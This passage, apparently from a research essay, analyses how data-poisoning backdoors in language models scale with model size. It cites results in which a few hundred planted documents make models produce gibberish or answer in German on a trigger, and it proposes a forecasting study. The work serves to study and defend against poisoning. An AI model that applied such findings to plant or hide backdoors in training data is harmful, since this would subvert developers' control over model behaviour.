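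Clarke and colleagues express their explanation, that clean examples single out the trigger, as a small regression model. Without those examples, its penalty on large weights favours attributing the behaviour to the task. The MNIST and Qwen3-8B results agree, which makes a shared cause more plausible, and the MNIST version takes little enough compute to vary the penalty and the amount of contrast over hundreds of runs. But the MNIST version doesn't show where the effect stops. Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters learned to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists without any clean ones, reaching 74% in one run.

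### Predicting a model before training it

The best way to test an extrapolation is to fit a formula to small models and record its prediction for a much larger one before training that larger model. Nobody seems to have published such a test for data poisoning. Souly and colleagues checked their fitted formulas on held-out results, but only within the range of settings they had already tested. Clean training loss would be easier to predict because it follows smooth power laws in model size, data and computation, as Halder and colleagues note. Attack success can jump from zero to 100%, so it would be better to predict the poison count at which half the runs succeed.

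Souly and colleagues' results allow a retrospective test of the idea. With 250 poisoned documents planted, the three smaller models began producing gibberish after training on roughly 190, 110 and 145 of them. If the number needed is constant, the average of these predicts about 150 for the largest model, which in fact needed 140 to 150. If the attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training text, scaling up from the 7-billion-parameter model would predict about 270, more than were planted, so the attack should have failed. The two predictions differ clearly even though the largest model was trained on less than twice as much text as the next largest.

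Hu and colleagues' results show how such a test can be inconclusive. A straight line through the log-odds of success for their two smaller models, plotted against the logarithm of size, gives these predictions for the largest:

| Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion, predicted | 4 billion, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File paths | 13.1% | 51.9% | 84% | 92.7% |
| Rare characters | 2.1% | 4.0% | 6.7% | 10.5% |

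Both predictions are too low. But for the rare characters, individual runs of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20%, so a prediction of 6.7% can't be rejected. A straight line also fits any two points perfectly, so the fit can't show how uncertain the prediction is.

A more informative design would use at least four small model sizes, with enough runs at each to locate the threshold, and would vary model size and clean data separately. The researchers would publish the competing predictions with error ranges, then train several copies of a model far outside the fitted range. Fitting on models with up to 600 million parameters and predicting one with 13 billion would test the predictions across a 22-fold increase in both model size and training text. The gap between the 13-billion-parameter model and the estimate for Grok 4 is 160-fold, so another 22-fold increase from 13 billion would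 still fall short by a factor of about seven.
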